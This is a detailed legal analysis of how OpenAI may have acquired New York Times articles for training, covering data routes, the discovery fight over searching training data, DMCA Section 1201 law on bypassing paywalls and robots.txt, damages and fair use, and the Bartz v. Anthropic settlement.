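| Route | Who obtains the text from the publisher | Does OpenAI bypass a barrier? | Where a record may survive |
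|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | CCBot | No | The dated archive file and the publisher's server logs |
| WebText and similar datasets | A program OpenAI runs | Depends on the paywall and the program | The list of links, the collection code and the server logs |
| OpenAI's own crawler | GPTBot or another OpenAI crawler | Only if it gets text the server would otherwise withhold | Crawl logs at OpenAI and the publisher |
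| Search index | Microsoft's crawler | No | Bing's index and records of what Microsoft sent OpenAI |
| Retrieval | Browse, after a user's question | Depends on the paywall and how Browse requests the page | The conversation and the server logs |
| AI browser | The user's browser | Not if the user is a subscriber; debatable if the text is hidden | The user's chat history |
| Pasted text | The user | No | The conversation |

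### The Times's articles in the training data

The Times's website ranked fifth on OpenAI's published list of the most common domains in WebText, with 333,160 entries. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on an expanded version called WebText2. The Times relies on an open-source re-creation of WebText2, which includes 209,707 different Times web addresses, or 1.23 percent of all sources in the re-creation.

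WebText2 made up less than 4 percent of the data available for GPT-3 but 22 percent of the mix that OpenAI trained on. A typical passage from WebText2 was used more than five times as often as it would have been if OpenAI had sampled datasets in proportion to their size. OpenAI said that it sampled more often from datasets it considered higher quality. The Times reasonably takes this as evidence that its articles were especially valuable to OpenAI, but the same weighting applied to everything else that Reddit users had linked to.

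The numbers for Common Crawl are much larger. According to the Times, the archive has at least 16 million unique records of its content and more than 66 million in total, including recipes, product reviews from Wirecutter and sports coverage from The Athletic. But OpenAI used a filtered version, so it did not necessarily train on every record. The Mozilla Foundation, which has studied Common Crawl's role in AI, calls it dubious to claim that models have trained on nearly the "entire internet".

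None of these figures is a count of paywalled articles. A web address in a dataset does not show whether OpenAI had the whole article or only the opening. Common Crawl has operated since 2007, and any copies it made in its first few years came from a Times website that was still largely free.

OpenAI says that more than 95 percent of the works the Times is suing over were published before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Those oldest articles were in print long before the Times had a website, and they are online because the Times digitized its archive. The relevant fact for them is how the website treated archive pages when someone copied them, not how it treated current news.

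Much less is publicly known about later models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the training dataset. To learn more, the publishers had to search OpenAI's data themselves.

### The dispute over searching OpenAI's data

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how it had used Times articles in training. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyers told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang ordered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided.

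The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of their inspection. In November they told Wang that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to that machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run.

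On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they called a two-year effort to hide its ability to do such searches. Their main evidence is the testimony of Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to answer questions on its behalf. Wang found that Monaco was poorly prepared for his first deposition in January and ordered a second, which took place in April, six weeks after the deadline for gathering facts.

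According to the publishers, Monaco's testimony showed that OpenAI already had search tools when the publishers sued. OpenAI had built them for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and prevent regurgitation. The publishers say one set searched the training datasets for their articles. From these results, OpenAI kept the Times content that a model was likely to repeat and removed the rest. Other tools stripped personal information from ChatGPT conversations and tested them, and by June 2023 OpenAI had 78 million conversations prepared this way.

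The public version of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's answers, so outsiders must rely on the publishers' description of them. OpenAI had told the publishers in early 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched their request. That might be true, because a tool for finding passages that a model is likely to repeat would not necessarily find all 10.8 million articles. But if OpenAI could already pick Times articles out of its training data, it should have told Wang so before she sent the publishers' experts to San Francisco.

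The motion also concerns conversation records, which are the main evidence of ChatGPT retrieving articles and users pasting them in. The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, including some after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They also say it replaced about 10 percent of the 20 million conversations in the agreed sample, leaving too few in which ChatGPT had used retrieval. The sample OpenAI first handed over had more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "mind boggling". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026.

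The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's conversations contained substantial use and regurgitation of their articles. They also want the judge to tell the jury about those findings and order OpenAI to pay their costs. The findings would help the publishers on retrieval and outputs. But even if the judge granted the whole motion, that would not establish how OpenAI obtained its training data or prove that it got past a paywall.

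OpenAI denies the accusations. O'Brien and Noveck quote spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who called them "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people not involved in the case. In its formal response in August, OpenAI said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the conduct at issue routine for a heavily contested case.

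The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Bloomberg Law reported that Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions in March 2026. Wang's findings about Monaco's preparation and the redactions give the publishers a stronger starting point than most parties seeking sanctions have. But those findings are about how OpenAI behaved in discovery, and Wang has not found that OpenAI lied about its search tools.

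### One article, with and without a bypass

Suppose that a newspaper publishes an investigation for subscribers only in 2019. Its server sends the full text to every visitor, and a script hides all but the opening from people without a subscription. In 2021 the paper tightens its system, and from then on the server sends other visitors only the opening. (The newspaper is imaginary, and the change is not meant to describe the Times's website.)

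In one scenario, CCBot requests the page a week after publication and saves the full text. OpenAI downloads that part of Common Crawl's archive in 2020, filters out low-quality pages, removes duplicates and extracts the article's text. It then splits the text into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and trains a model to predict each token from the ones before it. The newspaper's logs show a visit from CCBot but none from OpenAI. Tightening the paywall in 2021 does not affect the copy OpenAI already has.

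In the other version, CCBot never visits the page. An OpenAI engineer wants the article for a new dataset in 2022, but the server sends only the opening. The engineer gets the rest by writing a program that the server treats as a subscriber. OpenAI itself has now bypassed the paywall. It processes the text and trains the model on it as before, so nobody could tell from the model's answers how OpenAI got the article.

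The newspaper's lawyers would have to look at records instead, such as the engineer's code, if it still exists, and the server logs, which might show one "subscriber" opening thousands of articles in an hour. The text could help too. If the newspaper corrected a figure in 2020 and OpenAI's copy has the new figure, the copy can't have come from a page that CCBot saved in 2019. The lawyers would still have to rule out that OpenAI found the corrected article on another website.

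## Whether passing a paywall breaks the anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from bypassing certain technical barriers around copyrighted works, even if they never infringe a copyright. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026), lawmakers compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a book. An engineer who impersonates a newspaper's subscribers to take its articles has probably broken this law, while someone who saves text that the newspaper's server sends to every visitor probably hasn't. But the Times has not sued OpenAI for circumvention, and it may be too late to add that claim to this case.

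### What a plaintiff has to show

A claim under Section 1201(a)(1) has four elements: a technological measure was in place, it effectively controlled access to a copyrighted work, the defendant circumvented it, and the defendant did so without the copyright owner's authority.

Congress did not separately define "technological measure." Passwords, encryption and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to let people in and keep programs out) are typical examples. A newspaper's terms of use don't qualify, because they are only a contract. A measure "effectively controls access" if it normally "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" that the owner has authorized, such as entering a password. The measure doesn't have to be hard to defeat. Film studios have won cases over DVD encryption even though hackers broke it in 1999.

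Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or doing something else to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. This is unlawful only if the copyright owner hasn't authorized it.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), the act bans bypassing access controls but not copy controls, though it bans trafficking in tools that defeat either kind. Access controls limit who can see a work, while copy controls let people see it but stop them from copying it. The distinction is a problem for record companies that sue over downloads from YouTube, where anyone can play the music for free. It is less of a problem for newspapers, since a paywall is meant to limit who can read an article.

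*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), a decision by a federal judge in Massachusetts in a case against the AI music generator Suno, reviews two decades of rulings on these definitions. It concludes that a measure can control access even if many people have a legitimate way through it. VidAngel, a film-streaming company, could lawfully have watched its DVDs on a licensed player, but an appeals court found that it had circumvented their encryption by decrypting them with other software.

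However, a measure doesn't control access if people can readily reach the work by another route. The printer maker Lexmark lost on this point in 2004. Its printers ran a check to block other companies' toner cartridges, and Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the printer's software. But anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The appeals court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

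Saylor also found that someone who uses the authorized way in without permission doesn't circumvent the measure. In a 2004 New York case, a company entered a competitor's website with a password issued to somebody else. The judge ruled that the company had bypassed the owner's permission but not the barrier. If the "hack" that an OpenAI employee mentioned to Greg Brockman was a borrowed Times login, it may have broken the subscription terms, but under this reasoning it did not violate Section 1201.

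### Stein's ruling on robots.txt

Judge Stein has already ruled on one circumvention claim against OpenAI. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had scraped its websites despite instructions in robots.txt not to. It argued that robots.txt was an access control and that a crawler had to "actively and intentionally override" those instructions to reach the articles.

On December 15, 2025, Stein (2025) dismissed the claim in *Opinion & Order* for two independent reasons. He found that robots.txt does not control access. It is a request, and a crawler can collect the page without supplying information or going through any process. Stein compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn.

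He also found that even if robots.txt were an access control, OpenAI had not circumvented it. Relying on an earlier New York ruling, he held that circumvention requires an affirmative act that "disables or voids" the measure, similar to decryption or hacking, and that disregarding an instruction is not enough.

Ziff Davis relied on a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which a judge treated robots.txt as a technological measure. Stein found that case different because the file actually prevented people from viewing old pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The Pennsylvania judge had also warned against applying the finding to robots.txt files in general.

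In the rest of the ruling, Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment and most of its federal trademark claim. He let Ziff Davis pursue its claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by users, and that it had removed copyright notices from articles and distributed the copies. He also paused the case for newer models, including GPT-5.

Ziff Davis doesn't typically use paywalls, so Stein had no reason to discuss them. His first reason mostly helps a publisher with a paywall. A server that won't send an article until the reader logs in is doing more than making a request, and the reader has to supply information to log in. His second reason is less helpful to publishers, because "disables or voids" sounds narrower than the statute's "avoid" and "bypass". A company that used deception to get through a paywall could argue that it had disabled nothing because the paywall still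 worked.

### Other suits over scraping

By May 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty suits under Section 1201 over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data, according to Chambers. The YouTube cases mostly concern the site's "rolling cipher", which encrypts the address of each media file with a method that changes periodically. In the Suno case, the record companies allege that Suno used the free programs YT-DL and YT-DLP to get past the cipher. Suno answers that people can play the same songs free, so the cipher only prevents copying. In August 2026 Saylor let the record companies add the claim, but said he would need evidence of how the cipher and the programs work.

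A July 2026 ruling in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity is more useful to the Times because it comes from Stein's court. SerpApi sells search data, and Perplexity makes an AI search engine. Reddit accuses them of collecting Reddit posts by getting past SearchGuard, which keeps automated programs out of Google's search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), SerpApi allegedly used proxy servers and false browser identities to make its requests look human. The defendants replied that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any person could read.

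Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed. He compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition lock that opens a house only for the people who live there. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, since the company allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them. OpenAI's use of Common Crawl's archive looks different, because nothing made public shows that OpenAI directed the crawler.

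Earlier in July, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same system, as PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports. She found that when search results contained no copyrighted works, SearchGuard was not controlling access to any. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* explains that for results with licensed images, Google had to allege that the images' owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect them. She gave Google 21 days to revise that part of its suit. Engelmayer reached a different result because Reddit had described its agreement with Google in more detail. A newspaper would have little trouble showing authorization, because it owns most of its articles and runs its own paywall.

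The Toronto Star, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. Unlike the Times, they accuse OpenAI of circumvention as well as infringement, and they rely on robots.txt and the subscription restrictions on their websites. Canada's Copyright Act defines circumvention much as Section 1201 does. In November 2025 an Ontario judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the court had no jurisdiction, but did not decide whether OpenAI had circumvented anything.

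An earlier Canadian ruling did concern a news paywall. An employee of Parks Canada, the national parks agency, had bought a subscription to the news site Blacklock's Reporter and shared the password with colleagues. In 2024 a Federal Court judge found that using the password was not circumvention. This matches the New York ruling on borrowed passwords, though neither decision binds the Ontario court.

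| Suit | Barrier | Latest known ruling on circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | robots.txt | Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 |
| Cordova v. Huneault | YouTube's rolling cipher | A California judge let the claim proceed in January 2026 |
| Record companies v. Uncharted Labs, maker of the music generator Udio | YouTube's rolling cipher | A New York judge let the claim proceed in April 2026 |
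| Google v. SerpApi | SearchGuard | Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it in July 2026, with leave to amend part |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | SearchGuard | Engelmayer let the claim proceed in July 2026 |
| Record companies v. Suno | YouTube's rolling cipher | Saylor let the plaintiffs add the claim in August 2026 |
| Canadian publishers v. OpenAI | robots.txt and subscription restrictions | None; the court has decided only that it has jurisdiction |

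The American judges in these cases decided only whether the allegations, if true, would violate Section 1201. None found that a defendant had broken the law, and none of the cases concerned a news paywall.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Stein and Engelmayer, may settle some of the disagreement. Yout, which makes software for downloading YouTube videos, lost in a Connecticut court in 2022, and its appeal to the Second Circuit was still pending in May 2026. Yout argues that YouTube has no access control because anyone can watch its videos, and contrasts them with content behind a paywall. The Times could therefore have a good claim even if Yout wins.

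### Applying the law to different paywalls

A newspaper's claim is strongest if its server checks for a subscription before sending the full article. The reader then has to supply information that the newspaper has authorized, which closely fits the statutory definition. A program would probably be circumventing the paywall if it forged a subscriber's credentials, or if it pretended to be Google's crawler to exploit the exception the Times makes for search engines. Reddit made a similar allegation about false identities, and Engelmayer found it sufficient at that stage. But if an OpenAI employee had bought a subscription and used it to download thousands of articles, the cases on passwords suggest that this would not be circumvention.

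OpenAI could also argue that the Times's paywall left another route open, because another newspaper had republished the same article free on its website. It isn't clear that this would work. In Lexmark's case and the later cases that Saylor discussed, the other route led to the same copy of the work, such as the software in a customer's own printer. None of those cases involved a second copy on somebody else's website.

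The claim is much weaker if the server sends everyone the full article and a script in the browser hides it. A crawler that saves the file without running the script resembles a Lexmark customer reading the printer's memory. Stein's test also seems to require disabling the script, which the crawler hasn't done.

A person who deletes the overlay or switches off scripts in a browser does take an affirmative step. The publisher could call this "deactivating" the paywall, but it would still have to show that the overlay controlled access to text the reader had already received. The Connecticut judge in Yout's case was receptive to a similar argument. He found an access control on YouTube partly because the page had no download button, even though users could download the files with an ordinary Chrome browser. A judge who followed his reasoning might find that an overlay is an access control too.

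Metered paywalls are harder to classify. A reader who has used up the month's free articles might delete the cookie that counts them, so that the website treats the reader as a new visitor. The publisher could argue that this is like SerpApi making a program look human, and that Saylor's reasoning doesn't require a paywall to keep everyone out. OpenAI could reply that the paywall doesn't control access to the article, because a new visitor can open it without a password or other information.

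The publisher's argument is stronger if readers must register before they get any free articles, as the Times generally requires, because registration is a process the publisher has authorized. Even then, someone who opened a second account might be using that process without permission rather than circumventing it. None of the rulings above resolves this question, which could matter a good deal here because resetting a meter is one of the most common ways to get around a newspaper's paywall.

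The two published lines of the Brockman exchange are consistent with both a clear violation of Section 1201, such as forging credentials, and conduct that is lawful under it, such as using a borrowed password.

### Why fair use does not excuse circumvention

Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation. The leading Second Circuit case is Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). Film studios sued Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, after he posted a DVD decryption program on its website. Corley relied on Section 1201(c)(1), which preserves "rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". He argued that this allowed people to decrypt a film if they intended to make fair use of it.

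The court disagreed. In its view, Section 1201 applies to getting through the barrier, not to how someone uses the work afterward. The judges added that fair use doesn't guarantee people their preferred way of copying, and a critic who can't decrypt a DVD, for instance, can still film the screen.

Corley also helps OpenAI. The court understood Section 1201(c)(1) to mean that a use doesn't stop being fair just because someone obtained the work through illegal circumvention. The Times therefore can't defeat the fair use defense merely by proving that OpenAI violated Section 1201. It would have to persuade Stein that the conduct matters under the four factors.

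A company can win on fair use and lose on circumvention, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer at an AI company forges a subscriber's credentials to get a newspaper's articles and then trains a model on them. A court could find that the training was fair use and still order the company to pay damages for forging the credentials. If the articles came from Common Crawl instead, the company could lose on fair use and owe damages for infringement without having circumvented anything.

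Something like the first outcome happened in Apple's suit against Corellium, a company that makes virtual iPhones for security research. In 2020 a Florida judge ruled that Corellium had made fair use of Apple's software, but he let Apple's circumvention claim proceed. The companies settled the following year.

OpenAI has some room to argue that fair use should matter more than this. Corley had distributed a tool and did not claim to have made fair use of a film himself. Appeals courts elsewhere disagree about whether circumvention has to be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the requirement in 2010. If the Second Circuit adopted the requirement, a company whose copying was fair use could argue that its circumvention led to no infringement and so was lawful.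 Engelmayer did not need to decide whether a connection is required, because he found that Reddit had alleged one. Congress also lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years. One exemption allows researchers at nonprofit universities to break the encryption on electronic books for text and data mining, but OpenAI wouldn't qualify for it.

### What the Times has pleaded

The Times has not made a claim under Section 1201. In the amended complaint it proposed on June 25, 2026, it accused the defendants of direct infringement and vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement they had the power to stop), and accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's infringement. Its only claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act was under Section 1202, for removing copyright notices and similar information.

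The Times mentions its paywall in the complaint mainly to explain how it earns money and what it could lose. It argues that many people will use the defendants' products to read its articles if doing so lets them avoid the paywall. That argument concerns ChatGPT's users, not how OpenAI collected its data.

Stein's two orders of August 6, 2026 did not add a circumvention claim either. They followed a Supreme Court ruling in March, Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, which made it harder to hold a company liable for infringement by its users. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), the publishers had agreed to drop their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to users' infringement. They also gave up their trademark dilution claims. Stein dismissed these permanently,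 except for some of Ziff Davis's claims about newer models, which it can bring again. OpenAI's own account of the orders does not mention that the publishers had offered to drop these claims.

The Times and the Daily News papers also wanted to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, but Stein refused. He gave them 15 days to file complaints that conformed to his order, so they could not add a new claim under Section 1201. Ziff Davis had also asked to amend its complaint, but only to remove claims, not to revive its robots.txt claim.

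Even without a circumvention claim, the publishers can offer the paywall evidence on fair use, on whether OpenAI had an implied license and on whether any infringement was willful. They don't have to prove all four elements of circumvention to do so. But they can't collect damages for circumvention or ask Stein to declare that OpenAI violated Section 1201. If Stein thinks how OpenAI got its copies is relevant to fair use, he could weigh a deliberate workaround, such as using a borrowed password, against the company even if it was technically lawful. OpenAI could answer that he shouldn't hold lawful conduct against it.

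### Whether the Times could add the claim now

A plaintiff who wants to add a claim after the judge's deadline for amendments has to show good cause, which mostly means showing that it acted promptly once it had a reason to amend. The New York Times argued in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) that it had met this standard for its theories against Microsoft, because it had asked to amend within about three months of the Cox ruling and needed no further evidence from the defendants. But MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026) quotes Stein as finding no good cause "at this late stage of the litigations".

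A circumvention claim would be even harder to justify. The Times couldn't point to a change in the law as important as Cox, so it would have to rely on new evidence. But the deadline for gathering facts passed in early 2026, and the Times probably had the Brockman exchange when it proposed its amended complaint in June. If so, OpenAI would ask why the Times hadn't included the claim then. Both sides have since asked for summary judgment, and a new claim could require more evidence about how the paywall worked.

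Stein has been more flexible when the facts were already in the complaint. He had barred new claims in the book authors' case, but in October 2025 he let the authors pursue OpenAI for downloading pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that he considered this a new theory based on facts the authors had already alleged. The Times has alleged that OpenAI scraped articles from its websites, but it has not brought a count against OpenAI for getting past the paywall to do so.

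The record companies suing Suno had an easier time. They had learned from Suno's own answers in May 2025 that it had downloaded songs from YouTube and which programs it had used. Saylor also applied a more lenient rule, under which judges should freely allow amendments. The Times has a two-line exchange that doesn't identify a method, and would have to satisfy the stricter rule.

The Times would also face federal copyright law's three-year limit on civil claims, which applies to Section 1201. If the three years ran from each act of circumvention, a claim filed in December 2026 would cover only what OpenAI did from December 2023 onward, after it had already released GPT-4. The Times could ask the court to treat the new claim as part of its original suit, which would extend the claim back to December 27, 2020. It would have to show that the new claim arose from the same conduct as the original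 complaint.

The Second Circuit, however, starts the three years when a copyright owner discovers, or should have discovered, an infringement. If the same rule applies to circumvention, the Times could say it learned of the workaround only when OpenAI handed over its messages. OpenAI could reply that the Times should have noticed unusual visits in its server logs much earlier. Stein's 2025 refusal to dismiss the older infringement claims suggests OpenAI would have to prove this. OpenAI also argued in the Ziff Davis case that claims based on the WebText dataset were too old, but Stein did not consider the argument because OpenAI had raised it too late.

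So the time limit might not stop the Times, but the judge's deadline probably would. The Times could avoid the deadline by filing a separate lawsuit, but courts generally don't let a plaintiff split claims about the same events between two suits. Stein could dismiss the second suit as an attempt to get around his August order.

### How the damages would add up

A plaintiff who proves circumvention can ask for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and either actual losses plus the defendant's profits or statutory damages. Statutory damages range from $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention", as the court considers just. The court can reduce the award if the defendant had no reason to know it was breaking the law. Anyone injured by the violation can sue, even without owning the copyright, and Engelmayer accepted that Reddit's lost licensing income could qualify as an injury.

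The total depends mainly on what counts as one act. Suppose an engineer writes a program that forges a subscriber's credentials. It runs on 40 nights, logging in once each night and downloading 500 articles, or 20,000 in all.

| What the court counts | Number of acts | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workaround as a whole | 1 | $200 | $2,500 |
| Each login | 40 | $8,000 | $100,000 |
| Each article | 20,000 | $4 million | $50 million |

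The way the paywall works could help a court decide how to count the acts of circumvention. If the server checks the credentials once and then leaves the whole archive open until the program logs out, the program gets past the barrier 40 times. If the server checks them again for every article, the newspaper can argue for 20,000 acts. OpenAI would probably argue that there was only one act because the engineer created only one workaround.

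The phrase "per act" favors counting what the defendant did rather than what it obtained. In a 2007 case under Section 1202, a different part of the statute, a Pennsylvania judge found that the Associated Press had committed at most one violation by sending a photograph to more than a thousand subscribers. That case concerned the number of recipients, however, not the number of works. A court could still count each article if the program had to get past the paywall separately for each one.

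If OpenAI bypassed the paywall separately for each of the 6,030,928 articles in the Times's suit, statutory damages would be between $1.2 billion and $15.1 billion. There is no public evidence that it did. If the exchange with Brockman was about reading one article, the Times could get at most $2,500 in statutory damages for that act.

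## Whether the way a copy was obtained counts against fair use

The Times has no circumvention claim in this case, so the paywall message can hurt OpenAI mainly if Judge Stein thinks fair use depends partly on how a defendant got its copy. American judges have disagreed about that for forty years. Some have ruled that nobody can claim fair use without an authorized copy, and others think a defendant's honesty is irrelevant. The appeals court above Stein counts knowing use of an improperly obtained copy against the defendant, but only a little.

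### From a purloined manuscript to Google v. Oracle

The strict view goes back to the US Supreme Court's *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Time magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print 7,500 words of former president Gerald Ford's memoirs shortly before the book came out. Two or three weeks before Time's article was due, someone secretly brought the manuscript to Victor Navasky, the editor of The Nation. Navasky knew he wasn't supposed to have it. He quickly wrote a 2,250-word article that included 300 to 400 words of Ford's text. Time then canceled its article and refused to pay the second half of the fee.

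The Court ruled 6–3 against The Nation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that fair use "presupposes good faith", and she counted the magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript against it. But it is hard to tell how much the theft contributed to the ruling, because she had other strong reasons. The book was unpublished, The Nation meant to get ahead of the authorized excerpt, and the publishers lost $12,500 as a direct result. The Times's articles also differ from Ford's manuscript because the newspaper has published them, though some only for subscribers.

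In 1992 another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, took O'Connor's remark much further in Atari v. Nintendo. Atari had obtained Nintendo's program from the Copyright Office by falsely saying it needed the code for a lawsuit. The court concluded that a person must have an authorized copy to claim fair use. This is the best authority for the view that wrongful access defeats the defense, and the position of a company that forged a subscriber's login would be much like Atari's.

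Stein can't follow that rule, however, because the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected it in *Nxivm Corporation v. The Ross Institute* (2004). NXIVM sold expensive self-improvement seminars. Participants received a 265-page manual and signed agreements not to share it. One participant gave the manual to Rick Ross, who ran websites about groups accused of mind control. Ross posted two critical reports that quoted from it, one of which acknowledged that NXIVM tried to keep the manual confidential.

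The trial judge had found that the reports were probably fair use. The Second Circuit agreed, but said he should have considered more carefully how the critics got the manual. If they knew that their access was unauthorized, or that it came from someone's breach of duty, this weighed against them under the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. Their option of paying to enroll also weighed against them. The judges then assumed that the critics had acted in bad faith and still decided the first factor in their favor, because criticism is transformative. They added that bad faith should not weigh "very heavily" and generally contributes little to the analysis.

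Judge Dennis Jacobs joined the decision but wanted courts to stop considering bad faith in fair use cases altogether. "Copyright is not about virtue", he wrote in a separate opinion. In his view, a critic who tricks someone into handing over a manuscript may face other lawsuits or even criminal charges, but the trick doesn't change what the review contributes or whether anyone will read it in place of the book. He also worried that publishers would turn down valuable work if they could be liable for how an author had obtained a source.

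Jacobs relied partly on Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, a 1994 Supreme Court case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of a Roy Orbison song. The group had asked for permission and been refused. The Court said the refusal didn't count against fair use, and left open whether good faith matters. OpenAI can use Campbell too. It negotiated with the Times in 2023 without reaching an agreement, and under Campbell those talks don't show that it needed a license.

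The Supreme Court came closer to Jacobs's position in Google v. Oracle (2021), a case over Google's copying of parts of the Java programming platform for its Android phone software. The justices found fair use and, as a later federal ruling quotes them, repeated their "skepticism about whether bad faith has any role", but they did not overrule Harper & Row on the point. In 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Court said that judges should look objectively at what a defendant did with a work rather than at what the defendant intended.

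OpenAI could argue that these two decisions ended the bad-faith inquiry. The judges in NXIVM said they would keep following Harper & Row until the Supreme Court renounced it more clearly, and it is debatable whether an expression of skepticism is clear enough. Trial judges usually leave that question to the appeals court, so Stein will probably treat bad faith as relevant but give it even less weight than the Second Circuit did in 2004.

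### Bartz v. Anthropic

An AI company can avoid a finding of bad faith and still be liable for how it got its copies, as happened to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on June 23, 2025, and considered the different copies separately.

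Anthropic had first collected books from pirate sites. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew that all three collections were pirated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the alternative to piracy as a "legal/practice/business slog".

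In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked some major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

| Copies | How Anthropic got the books | Alsup's ruling | Main reason |
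|---|---|---|---|
| Copies used to train models | From its library of bought and pirated books | Fair use | Training was highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing text |
| Scans kept in the library | It bought print books | Fair use | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and stayed inside the company |
| Pirated copies kept in the library | It downloaded them free | Not fair use | They replaced books it could have bought, and it kept them for any future purpose |

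Anthropic argued that the downloads were excused because it had copied the books for a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed because Anthropic never used some of the books for training and kept others after deciding that it would not train on them again. Hundreds of engineers could also make copies from its library for other uses. Alsup decided that building a permanent, general-purpose library was a separate use and that it wasn't transformative.

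He also said, more broadly, that pirating books a company could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately uses the copies for something transformative and then deletes them. But he said he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, so the remark isn't binding even on other judges in California.

Alsup expressly did not base his decision on bad faith, although Anthropic had accepted for purposes of its motion that it had acted in bad faith. He wrote that what a copyist says or thinks matters only as evidence of what the copyist does with the work. He used Anthropic's internal messages this way, to show that it had been building a library. He thought bad faith could still matter later, in deciding whether the infringement was willful.

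On its page about the Times lawsuit, OpenAI cites Alsup's decision as confirmation that training is fair use, but doesn't mention that he ordered a trial over the pirated library. The two rulings are compatible because he treated acquisition and training as different uses. He did not exclude pirated books from his ruling on training, so Anthropic could lawfully train on a pirated book and still owe its author damages for downloading it.

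### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic settled before the trial, agreeing in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the agreement as the first major AI copyright settlement. Several people have since appealed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

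The settlement covers 482,460 books and pays about $3,000 for each, before lawyers' fees. By April 2026 authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the books. Statutory damages usually start at $750 per work, so if Anthropic had lost on every book at trial, it could have owed from about $362 million to $72 billion, the maximum for willful infringement. This helps explain why Anthropic paid so much over downloading after it had won on training. The authors had reasons to settle too. Alsup thought their case on the downloads was strong but might not succeed, and Anthropic was asking an appeals court to review his decision to let them sue as a class.

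In return, the authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past acquisition of their books and past training on them. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. A settlement sets no precedent, so Stein doesn't have to take it into account.

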